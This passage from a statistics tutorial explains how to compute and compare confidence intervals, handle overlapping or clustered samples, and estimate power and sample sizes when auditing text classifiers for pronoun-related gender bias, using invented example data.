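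Greenland and colleagues' second rule and Cumming's guide require independent samples, so they fail badly for pronoun swaps, where the same texts appear in both versions. In the invented swap results, the simple intervals run from 28.3% to 34.1% with *she* and from 26.8% to 32.4% with *he*. Each interval contains the other version's measured rate, yet the paired test gave a p-value of 0.017.

### Intervals of 83% or 84%

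Some researchers draw narrower intervals so that readers can compare them by eye. If two groups have equal standard errors, their error rates must differ by at least 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Intervals that extend half that distance, 1.39 standard errors, on each side of the measured rates stop overlapping when the difference reaches that size. These are confidence intervals of about 83%.

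Simulations support the calculation. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, arrived at confidence levels of 83% to 84% for normally distributed estimates. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, extended the work to the asymmetric intervals ecologists often use for wildlife counts. They drew two samples from the same population, so that any difference was due to chance, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 48 populations. In a typical case, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and the 84% intervals 95.4%. A test at the 0.05 level should find no difference in 95% of such cases, so the 84% intervals match such a test much more closely.

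In the running example, the 84% intervals are 31.1% to 38.9% for the female group, 25.6% to 30.4% for the male group and 26.4% to 31.6% for *they* or *them*. The female interval does not overlap the male one and slightly overlaps the one for *they* or *them*, as it should.

The 84% rule works less well for groups of very different sizes. If one standard error is three times the other, 84% intervals fail to overlap by chance about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An example would be comparing the 700 texts with male pronouns to a group of about 78 texts with a similar error rate. Neopronoun groups may well be that small or smaller. The rule also fails for correlated estimates.

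Armstrong and Poirier suggest testing every pair first, then choosing a confidence level at which the pairs whose intervals overlap are the ones with no significant difference. Any level from about 81% to 88% would work for the three groups here. The chart must state the level used, because an 84% interval looks more precise than a 95% interval but is more likely to miss a group's true error rate.

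*Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) proposes a way to compare learning algorithms by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, while controlling the error probabilities. It accepts that a two-sample test is more powerful, but argues that overlap is useful for informal analysis and presentation. That is reasonable for a chart with many groups, but with two pronoun groups, a confidence interval for the difference in error rates can be calculated in one line.

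### Texts that belong to both groups

The formula for the gap's standard error assumes that the groups share no texts. The running example satisfies this condition, but a tweet that contains both *she* and *him* belongs to two groups.

Suppose the tester finds another 100 tweets with both kinds of pronoun, and the classifier errs on 40 of them. Adding them to both groups gives 145 errors in 400 texts (36.25%) for the female group and 236 in 800 (29.5%) for the male group. The gap is now 6.75 points, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of 2.9 points. That standard error is too large because an unusually hard batch of mixed tweets would raise both error rates together, and much of the increase would cancel out in the subtraction.

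Derrick, Dobson-McKittrick and colleagues (2015), in *Test statistics for comparing two proportions with partially overlapping samples*, correct for this by subtracting a covariance term, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together:

standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × covariance )

A mixed tweet has the same result in both groups, either right or wrong. In that case the term is

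covariance = *m* × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *n*₁ × *n*₂ )

where *m* is the number of shared texts, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes including shared texts. The corrected standard error is about 2.6 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 11.9 points. Without the correction, it would run from 1.1 to 12.4.

The formula corrects the standard error but not the gap, which the mixed tweets shrink. If there were 900 mixed tweets with a 30% error rate, the gap would fall to 2.1 points, even though the classifier's predictions for all other tweets would stay the same.

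The simplest remedy is to leave mixed tweets out of the comparison and report them as a separate group. A mixed tweet has only one result, so it adds no evidence of a difference between the groups, and leaving it out does little to make a real difference harder to find. Derrick and colleagues object to discarding data in general for that reason, but their shared items are people who give two answers, such as members of a support group who report at two times of year whether they are satisfied with life. Changes in those answers are evidence about the difference between the two times.

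A tester may still want error rates for all texts that contain *she* and all texts that contain *he*, perhaps because a product will handle them that way. The covariance formula then applies. Bland and Butland's *Comparing proportions in overlapping samples* describes a method that doesn't assume shared and unshared items have the same error rate, so it suits a test set whose mixed tweets have an unusually high one. The tester can also use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing texts from the whole test set and recalculating both error rates and the gap. Each mixed tweet drawn counts in both groups, so the results reflect the correlation.

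### Comparing a group with the whole test set

iSEA's automatic search compares each group with the error rate of the whole test set, which includes the group itself. In the running example, the female group's 35% is 5.3 points above the overall rate of 29.7%. But the 300 texts with female pronouns contribute to that 29.7%. The other 1,300 texts have 370 errors, or 28.5%, so the gap between the female group and the rest is 6.5 points.

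When Thrul (2014), in *Resampling and compare full sample with subsamples*, asked a statistics mailing list how to compare part of a sample with the whole, another member derived the general relationship. If *W* is the group's share of the test set, the overall error rate is *W* times the group's rate plus (1 − *W*) times the rate of the rest. It follows that

group − whole = (1 − *W*) × (group − rest)

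The female group makes up 18.75% of the texts, so its difference from the whole test set is 0.8125 times its difference from the rest, or 0.8125 × 6.5 = 5.3. This reduction is greater for larger groups. A group with 80% of the texts would differ from the whole by only a fifth as much as it differs from the rest.

The shrinkage wouldn't affect the p-value if the tester also shrank the standard error, but this step is easy to forget. The correct p-value is about 0.03. A tester who treated the female group and the whole test set as independent samples would get about 0.07. One who treated the whole set's error rate of 29.7% as a known constant would get about 0.05, and the female group's interval, which starts at 29.6%, just includes that rate.

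Comparing the group with the rest of the test set avoids this problem, because the two share no texts and the ordinary formula applies. The gap is then 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 12.5. To report the difference from the overall rate instead, the tester can multiply these figures by 0.8125, which gives 5.3 points and an interval from 0.5 to 10.1. The same problem arises in official statistics. NCES's *t Test for Partly Overlapping Groups*, which covers American school assessments, requires an adjusted standard error when analysts compare a state with the nation or Houston with Texas.

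When testing for gender bias, it is often better to compare the female and male groups directly than to compare one group with the rest of the test set. Most tweets in a typical collection may contain no third-person pronoun, so a gap between the female group and everything else could exist only because tweets about people are harder to classify.

### Corrections to iSEA's statistics

Yuan and colleagues describe their null hypothesis as "the error rate in the subpopulation is higher than the baseline error rate". The test is supposed to support this claim, so it should be the alternative hypothesis. With their wording, a small p-value would be evidence that the group's error rate is not higher. Elsewhere they treat small p-values as evidence of a difference, so the mistake may only be in the wording.

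The null hypothesis should be either that the group's true error rate equals that of the rest or that it is no higher. The second version is one-sided, which suits a search only for high error rates, and Greenland and colleagues defend one-sided tests for one-sided questions. A test for gender bias should normally be two-sided, since the classifier could do worse on either group.

Yuan and colleagues also write that the p-value indicates the probability that the observed difference "could have occurred by chance". But as Greenland and colleagues point out, the p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone was at work, so it can't also be the probability that this assumption is true.

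iSEA's rule that a narrower interval means greater significance fails even in simple cases. Greenland and colleagues contrast two intervals for a difference, one from 5 to 40 and the other from −5 to 10. The first is more than twice as wide, but only the first excludes zero. In the running example, the female group's interval is wider than the male group's (10.8 points against 6.7), yet the female result is more significant. Comparing each group with the remaining texts gives a p-value of 0.03 for the female group and about 0.19 for the male group, whose error rate is 3 points lower than that of the rest.

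## How far intervals can be trusted in small groups

The Wald interval works well enough for the three groups in the running example, which contain between 300 and 700 texts. Groups with neopronouns are usually much smaller. Suppose the tester searches a larger collection and finds 12 texts with *xe* and 12 with *ze*. The classifier errs on five of the *xe* texts and none of the *ze* texts. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the *ze* group then ranges from 0% to 29%, depending on the method.

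### The Wald interval with 12 texts

With *x* for the number of errors, *n* for the number of texts and p̂ for the measured error rate, the Wald interval is

p̂ ± *z* √( p̂(1 − p̂) / *n* )

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the *xe* group, this gives 41.7% plus or minus 27.9 points, or 13.8% to 69.6%. For the *ze* group, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, the tester would be certain that the classifier never errs on texts with *ze*. But even a classifier with a true error rate of 10% gets 12 texts out of 12 right 28% of the time.

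The Wald formula goes wrong because it calculates the uncertainty from the measured error rate. If a sample happens to contain unusually few errors, both the rate and its standard error come out too low, which makes the interval too narrow. The interval can also include impossible values, as with one error in 12, where the 95% interval runs from −7% to 24%.

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can be poor in small groups, especially if errors are rare. With 12 texts and a true error rate of 10%, the Wald interval contains the true rate in only 71% of samples.

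### The bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap, the simple version described earlier for iSEA, takes the middle 95% of the error rates in redrawn samples. For the *xe* group, that range is 16.7% to 66.7%, or two to eight errors in 12.

The *ze* group contains no errors, so every simulated sample has an error rate of zero. The interval again runs from 0% to 0%, however many samples the computer draws. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which compares interval methods for language model tests, warns of the same problem.

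iSEA's automatic search leaves out such small groups, but a user who builds a neopronoun concept by hand could easily run into this problem.

Bootstrap intervals remain common in research on bias. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used 1,000 resamples to put intervals around correlations between models' stereotypes and word patterns in their training text. They marked types of bias with fewer than 100 samples in lighter colours. The formulas below are better than the bootstrap for error rates, which are proportions, but they don't apply to correlations, so the bootstrap is easier to justify in that study.

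### Wilson and Agresti-Coull

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids relying on the measured rate for the standard error. For every possible true rate *p*, it asks whether the measured rate is within 1.96 of the standard errors that *p* itself would produce. It keeps each *p* for which

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

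( *x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √( *x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4 ) ) / ( *n* + *z*² )

For the *xe* group, *z*² is 3.84, so the centre is (5 + 1.92) / 15.84, or 43.7%. The second part of the formula gives 24.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 19.3% to 68.0%. With no errors, the interval runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 24.2% for 12 texts. If the true error rate is 10%, Wilson intervals from groups of 12 contain it in 97% of samples, compared with 71% for Wald intervals.

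The centre of the Wilson interval is closer to 50% than the measured rate is. Anglin explains that the centre is a weighted average of the measured rate and 50%, as if the tester had added about four texts and the classifier had got half of them wrong. Four extra texts hardly change the result in a group of 300.

Agresti and Coull turned this observation into a simpler method in 1998. The tester adds two errors and two correct answers to the data and then uses the Wald formula:

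p̃ = (*x* + 2) / (*n* + 4)

p̃ ± *z* √( p̃(1 − p̃) / (*n* + 4) )

For the *xe* group, p̃ is 7/16 and the interval runs from 19.4% to 68.1%. For the *ze* group, p̃ is 2/16 and the interval runs from −3.7% to 28.7%, so the tester would report 0% to 28.7%. A slightly different version in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) adds *z*² observations (3.84 for a 95% interval) instead of four.

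In *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, Kahouadji (2025) tested adding different numbers of observations for every sample size from 1 to 1,000 and true rates from 1% to 99%. Adding four gave the best results for 95% intervals, three for 90% and six for 99%.

### Clopper-Pearson and the Bayesian interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which *x* or more errors would occur in only 2.5% of samples. Its upper end is the rate at which *x* or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. The *ze* group has no errors, so the upper end is the value of *p* that solves

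(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.025

which is 26.5%. In general, the ends are percentiles of Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

lower end = 2.5th percentile of Beta( *x*, *n* − *x* + 1 )

upper end = 97.5th percentile of Beta( *x* + 1, *n* − *x* )

When there are no errors, the lower end is simply zero, and when every text is an error, the upper end is 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage, whatever the true rate, but it gives a wider interval, 15.2% to 72.3% for the *xe* group. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that many statisticians regard the method as the gold standard, but that it is generally considered too cautious unless the sample is large.

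A Bayesian interval requires a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the tester saw any data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *x* errors in *n* texts, the updated distribution is Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if the tester accepts the prior. The Jeffreys interval, another common Bayesian choice, adds one half to each count instead of one.

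| Method | 5 errors in 12 texts | No errors in 12 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 13.8% to 69.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 16.7% to 66.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 19.3% to 68.0% | 0% to 24.2% |
| Agresti-Coull | 19.4% to 68.1% | 0% to 28.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 15.2% to 72.3% | 0% to 26.5% |
| Bayesian (uniform prior) | 19.2% to 68.4% | 0.2% to 24.7% |

For the female group's 105 errors in 300 texts, all six methods agree to within about half a percentage point.

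### Coverage in simulations

Researchers measure each method's coverage by generating many artificial samples from a true rate that they choose.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. The bootstrap also fell short, even with 10,000 resamples per interval. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size, and they were narrower than Wald and bootstrap intervals with the same actual coverage.

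The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true error rates, including very low and very high ones, where the Wald interval does worst. For a group with an error rate near 35%, such as the female group, 100 texts would give coverage above 92.5%.

Anglin's simulations are closer to a pronoun-group test because they are designed for text classifiers. They use samples of 10 to 250 texts and classifiers that are right between 50% and 95% of the time. For accurate classifiers and samples of fewer than 50 texts, Wald coverage was often below 90%, and it sometimes fell to 60% or lower. The worst figures came from a classifier with a true error rate of 5%:

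| Texts | Wald coverage | Percentile bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 38.1% |
| 20 | 66% | 66% |

A classifier with an error rate of 5% makes no errors in 60% of samples of 10 texts. In those samples, the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed about 40%, which explains the 40.1% figure. The interval becomes less reliable as classifiers improve, because samples without errors become more common.

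In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest coverage was 89%, for 11 texts and an error rate of 5%. The Agresti-Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%. Some unevenness in coverage is unavoidable because a group of 12 texts has only 13 possible error counts, and so 13 possible intervals. A tiny change in the true rate can move it outside one of these intervals, which makes coverage drop suddenly.

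Anglin also adapted Agresti and Coull's idea to fix the bootstrap. Adding one artificial error and one artificial correct answer before resampling raised coverage to about 95% or higher. For the *ze* group, some resamples would then contain errors, so the interval could no longer shrink to a single point. This version is most useful for measures such as F1, which have no simple interval formula.

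Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested interval methods on artificial data and on small random subsets of large benchmarks, where the rate on the full benchmark served as the true rate. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals scored best on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true rate. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and Arawjo strongly advises against them for fewer than 100 items.

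### Choosing among the better methods

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple, but considers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable. Arawjo chose Wilson over Jeffreys mainly to avoid mixing Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods in one tool. An influential 2001 review by Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), the review recommended Agresti-Coull as a simple method for samples of more than 40.

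Part of the disagreement is about whether "95%" should be a minimum or a typical value. Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage for every possible true rate, while the coverage of Wilson intervals is slightly too low for some rates and slightly too high for others. A regulator who must never overstate certainty might prefer the guarantee. For most testers, a narrower interval with approximately the right coverage is more useful, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes Wilson as often recommended for general use for this reason.

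Critics of Bayesian intervals object that the choice of prior is arbitrary. A uniform prior treats an error rate of 95% as just as plausible as one of 5%, which is unrealistic for a classifier meant to be used. Bowyer and colleagues tested this objection by generating data from error rates that didn't fit the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in very small samples, but this problem soon faded as the samples grew.

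For pronoun groups, the choice among Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Bayesian intervals hardly matters. Their limits for the *xe* group differ by less than half a percentage point. Their upper limits for the *ze* group differ by 4.5 points, but all three intervals include a true error rate of 20%, while the Wald and bootstrap intervals exclude even 1%. The tester should choose a method before seeing the results and use it for every group. Wilson is an easy default, since Python's SciPy library includes it.

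A more practical disagreement is whether to compute an interval for 12 texts at all. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a limit Arawjo admits is only loosely based on the simulations. Anglin found good coverage with as few as 10 items. An interval from 19% to 68% is accurate in the sense that its method has the right coverage, but the tester learns very little from it. Reporting it is still better than reporting "42%" alone, because readers can see how uncertain that figure is.

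### How many texts a tester needs

Testers can avoid such wide intervals by deciding in advance how precise an error rate has to be. Anglin calculated how many texts a 95% Agresti-Coull interval requires for a given distance between its centre and either end:

| True error rate | Within 2.5 points | Within 5 points | Within 7.5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,288 | 320 | 140 | 78 |
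| 20% | 983 | 245 | 108 | 61 |
| 10% | 562 | 145 | 69 | 40 |
| 5% | 314 | 93 | 48 | 31 |

When the error rate is about 30%, a tester needs 78 texts to get an interval of plus or minus 10 points. If one tweet in 10,000 contained a neopronoun, the tester would have to search 780,000 tweets to find that many.

The table counts only texts that enter the calculation. If a quarter of a group's texts are negative, a tester who wants the error rate on negative texts needs four times as many texts in total as the table lists. Comparing groups within each label, as suggested in the section on pronoun swaps, therefore requires many more texts.

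### Authors and templates

All these formulas assume independent texts, but a classifier's results on tweets by one author or sentences from one template tend to be similar.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in errors that comes from differences between authors. If ρ is 0, knowing who wrote a text reveals nothing about whether the classifier will get it wrong. If ρ is 1, the classifier gets all of an author's texts right or all of them wrong. With *B* texts per author, the variance of the error rate increases by a factor called the design effect:

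design effect = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1)

Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent texts that would give the same precision. If the authors wrote different numbers of texts, the average can be used as an approximate value of *B*.

| 300 invented texts | Texts per author or template | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
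| 100 authors | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 250 |
| 10 authors | 30 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 |
| 10 templates | 30 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 |

If 100 authors wrote the female group's 300 texts, as in the first row, the standard error rises from 2.75 to 3.02 points, and the Wilson interval widens from 29.8–40.6% to 29.4–41.1%. The change is small, but if the male group had the same design effect, the 7-point gap between the groups would barely remain significant.

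The tester replaces *n* in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula with the effective sample size and keeps the measured error rate. When there are few authors, the effective size needs a further correction because so small a group gives only a rough estimate of how much authors differ. Anglin multiplies the effective size by (*z*/*t*)², where *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of authors minus one. For 10 authors, *t* is 2.26, and the effective size in the second row falls from 77 to 58.

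Having several texts by the same author widens intervals most in small groups. Suppose four people wrote the 12 texts with *xe*, three each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect reduces the effective sample size from 12 texts to 10, and the correction for having only four authors reduces it to below four. The Wilson interval then runs from 11% to 81%. Four authors are also too few to estimate ρ, so the tester would have to use a value from a larger group.

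Confidence intervals can be unreliable when they ignore that several texts come from the same person. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some people's texts than on others' (ρ of about 0.1). In samples of 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each, the ordinary Agresti-Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and the correction for the number of people raised it to 94.7%.

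The best solution is to collect texts from more people. With 400 texts and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin's interval extends 4.3 points either way if each person wrote 10 texts, and 9.3 points if each wrote 50.

How the tester collects texts also matters. Texts are clustered if the tester picks some users and downloads many tweets from each. But if the tester draws tweets at random from everything a large population wrote, the ordinary interval may be fine even though some authors appear more than once. Anglin simulated this second case with 1,200 texts, and the ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage.

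Texts by different authors can still be clustered. For example, 12 tweets by 12 people may all be about the same singer who uses *xe*, and one misunderstood song title could cause most of the errors. The tester should therefore record both who wrote each text and whom it is about.

### Resampling authors

Bootstraps can also account for clustering. The cluster bootstrap, used in the recipe for pronoun groups, draws whole sources (here, authors) instead of single texts. A hierarchical bootstrap does the same, then draws texts with replacement from each chosen author's texts.

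The second step accounts for chance in which texts each author wrote, so the hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals than the cluster bootstrap. In Anglin's simulations with 20 authors and about 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap had 91.7% coverage and the hierarchical bootstrap had 94.7%. Both included an artificial author with one error and one correct answer to keep the interval from collapsing to zero width. With only about three texts per author, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide, and Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap instead.

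*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses the same two-step procedure for coding tests in which a model attempts each problem several times. The procedure redraws the problems, then the attempts at each one. In simulations with 99 problems and five attempts each, its 95% intervals had coverage between 94.9% and 95.6%. Coverage would be much less accurate for a neopronoun group with four authors, because the procedure would have only four clusters to redraw instead of 99.

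Bowyer and colleagues are more pessimistic about methods that aren't Bayesian. They tested the clustered standard error that Miller recommends, which adds a term for every pair of texts in the same cluster that tend to go wrong together. In small samples, its intervals missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. They knew of no readily available alternative for clustered data, but Anglin's corrected Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, published a year later, largely provide one and require only a calculator and a value for ρ.

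### Mistakes that no interval covers

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the human labels. If annotators mislabel 10% of texts with female pronouns and 3% of those with male pronouns, even a perfect classifier will show a 7-point gap in error rates, and collecting more texts will not remove it.

Anglin suggests that researchers who test an LLM may not want to treat the human label as the truth whenever the two disagree. They can instead report measures of agreement that treat both sides equally. For negative texts, for example, one such measure is

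2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of texts that both label negative, *b* the number that only the human labels negative, and *c* the number that only the model does. This avoids blaming the model for every disagreement, but it doesn't reveal who was right.

Some testers save money by having an LLM write the reference labels. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests directly on such labels, even if they closely match people's. A small systematic bias in the labels can look like a real difference between groups, and a large sample makes that false difference look more certain.

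Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the texts, and the tester uses these labels to estimate how far the LLM's labels distort the result. In an invented example, the classifier's error rate is 30% on 2,000 texts labelled by the LLM. People also label 200 of those texts, and on these the error rate is 33% with the human labels and 29% with the LLM's. The LLM's labels make the rate 4 points too low, so the simplest corrected estimate is 34%. A refined version gives the LLM's labels less weight if they are poor. The correction works only if the human-labelled texts are a random sample, and it can't remove mistakes in the human labels.

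An interval also doesn't account for biased collection, as in the earlier example of celebrity feuds. A search for *xe* may find mostly arguments about neopronouns and few ordinary tweets about people who use them. Anglin describes another form of this problem, in which the same people's texts appear in both the training data and the test set. The classifier may then have learned their habits, and its error rate on new people will be higher than the interval suggests.

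A model may also be used on kinds of text that the test did not include. In a second scenario that Yuan and colleagues use to demonstrate iSEA, a model that compares pairs of sentences is 80% accurate on government documents and 72% accurate on travel writing. A test on 2,000 government items would give a 95% interval of about 78% to 82%, which is correct for government documents but much too high for travel writing. Language also changes over time. The 2017 tweets, for example, contained names that rarely or never appeared in Bob's training data. Neopronouns are recent and still changing, so a tester should report the dates of the texts and repeat the test on newer ones.

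## What a non-significant difference shows

In the running example, the error rates for *they* or *them* and for male pronouns differ by 1 point, with a p-value of 0.69. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3.9 to 5.9 points, so the data are consistent with no gap and also with a gap of 5 points. A non-significant result can mean that the true difference is tiny or that the test set was too small to reveal it, so it does not show that the classifier treats the two groups equally.

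Even people who know that a non-significant difference doesn't show equality can easily treat it as if it does. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write career plans for fictional people, some of them with an AI writing assistant. They measured the share of sentences in each essay that described independent or achievement-oriented behaviour. Among the 41 students with a neutral assistant, this share was 3.2 points higher in essays about men (p = 0.49). In the main text, they take this to suggest that neutral assistance introduces no stereotyping, but in an appendix they attribute it to insufficient power. The explanation in the appendix is right, because the interval for the gap runs from −5.4 to 12.2 points, which includes the significant 11.7-point gap among students who had no assistant. The two gaps also don't differ significantly from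 each other (p is about 0.24).

Yuan and colleagues suggested a more rigorous analysis of their gender example in iSEA. Such an analysis would include working out how large a gap the test could have detected and testing directly whether the groups' error rates are close enough to count as equal.

### Power and the smallest detectable gap

Power is the probability that a test finds a true difference of a given size. Suppose the classifier's true error rates are 33% for texts with female pronouns and 28% for texts with male pronouns. With 300 and 700 texts respectively, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points, so the measured gap must exceed 6.3 points to be significant. This happens in only about 35% of samples, so the test's power is about 35%. In the other 65%, the tester would report no significant difference, even though the true gap is 5 points.

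Researchers usually aim for 80% power. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives only 50%, because half of all samples produce a measured gap below the true one. To reach 80%, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × standard error of the gap

For the 300 and 700 texts, this is about 9 points. A tester who hasn't collected the texts yet can rearrange the formula to find how many each group needs:

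texts per group = 7.85 × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / gap²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the assumed true error rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. With rates of 33% and 28%, the formula gives about 1,330 texts per group.

| True error rates (invented data) | Gap | Power with 300 and 700 texts | Texts per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% and 28% | 3 points | 16% | 3,620 |
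| 33% and 28% | 5 points | 35% | 1,330 |
| 35% and 28% | 7 points | 58% | 690 |
| 37% and 28% | 9 points | 79% | 420 |

The size of the smaller group limits the test's power. If the tester kept the 300 female texts and added an unlimited number of male ones, the power to detect a 5-point gap would rise only from 35% to 45%.

For the 1,000 invented pronoun swaps, with their standard error of 0.63 points, the smallest detectable gap is only about 1.8 points.

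These calculations assume independent texts, so a tester with several texts per author should use the effective sample size. Ignoring dependence between texts can cause a very large error when an analysis reuses them. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of models that could be used to match people to jobs, criticises tests that compare every biography with many others. Each biography then appears in thousands of pairs, and counting the pairs as independent overstates the sample size by orders of magnitude.

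### Sample sizes for fairness audits

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, extend the formula to groups of unequal size and to auditors who are willing to tolerate a small gap. For error rates, their formula becomes

total texts = 7.85 × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*w* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *w*) ) / (gap − tolerated gap)²

where *w* is the first group's share of the texts. If 30% of the texts have female pronouns, as in the running example, finding a 5-point gap takes about 3,220 texts in total, compared with 2,650 if the groups are equal. The best split gives more texts to the group whose scores vary more. For error rates of 33% and 28% that is 51% to 49%, so equal groups are practically ideal.

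The test needs more texts if the auditor tolerates some gap. If the auditor tolerates 2 points and the true gap is 5, only the 3 points above the tolerance count towards a finding of unfairness, so each group needs nearly 3,700 texts instead of 1,330.

To use the formula, auditors must guess the error rates before the audit. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the guess on the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study, and advise treating the formula's result as a rough approximation.

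The sample size needed also depends on the measure. In one example, a model that predicts income, comparing true positive rates takes about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often the model predicts a high income. The true positive rate is calculated only from people who actually have a high income, which leaves out much of the sample.

*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict medical risks, estimates that finding an equalized-odds gap of 5 points with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. But its simulations give 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the right number is probably nearer 10,000. The median group in the audit had 308 patients, and none of the 78 groups reached 8,000.

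### Ethayarajh's bound

Ethayarajh (2020) gives a much more pessimistic estimate for gender bias in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* Ethayarajh wanted any gap estimated from a sample to have an interval around it, so that nobody would call a classifier biased or unbiased without enough evidence.

The method estimates the gap between the two groups' error rates by averaging one value per text. To get that value, the tester divides the text's error score, which is 0 or 1, by its group's share of all the texts, and makes the result negative if the text belongs to the second group. With two equal groups, each share is one half, so each value is 2, −2 or 0.

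Bernstein's inequality then limits how often an average of independent values can be far from its true value. The probability that the measured gap is off by more than *t* is at most

2 × exp( −*nt*² / ( 2σ² + 2*Ct*/(3γ) ) )

where *n* is the number of texts, σ² the variance of the contributions, *C* the largest possible cost and γ the smaller group's share. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *t* gives a 95% interval, which extends *t* on either side of the measured gap. Unlike the Wald interval, it doesn't rely on a bell curve, so it is valid for any number of texts if the variance is known or overestimated.

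Ethayarajh checked the method on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten genres such as fiction and government documents. The genres stood in for social groups, and Ethayarajh compared them by the share of annotators who disagreed with the official label. Because every pair in MNLI has a known genre, the true gaps were known too. For example, the disagreement rate was 15.4% for government texts and 12.4% for the rest. Ethayarajh then computed intervals from small samples. Even with 100 examples, the 95% intervals always contained the true gap, across all ten genres and 20 runs.

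That result confirms that the intervals are safe but suggests that they are too wide, because intervals with exactly 95% coverage would have missed the true gap about ten times in 200 attempts.

Ethayarajh's best-known result concerns a hypothetical coreference system that is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. To claim with 95% confidence that the system is biased, the interval must exclude zero. Rearranging the inequality gives

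*n* > ( 2σ² + 2*C*δ/(3γ) ) × 3.69 / δ²

where δ is the measured gap and 3.69 is the natural logarithm of 40. With δ = 0.05, *C* = 1, γ = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the tester needs 11,903 sentences. That is 3.8 times as many as the 3,160 in WinoBias, then the largest data set for this kind of test. With WinoBias itself, the measured gap would have to be at least 9.75 points. Ethayarajh concludes that existing data sets are too small to prove any but the most egregious biases.

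Most of the 11,903 comes from the value of σ². In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, Ethayarajh explains that 4 is the maximum possible variance. The variance reaches 4 only if every contribution is 2 or −2, which means that the system gets every sentence wrong. Such a system has no accuracy gap, so assuming a variance of 4 contradicts the 5-point gap in the example.

Using error rates of 33% and 28% instead gives a variance of about 1.22, and the requirement falls steeply:

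| Calculation for a measured gap of 5 points | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| Bernstein bound, maximum variance | 11,903 |
| Bernstein bound, variance for error rates of 33% and 28% | 3,690 |
| Bell curve, same variance | 1,870 |
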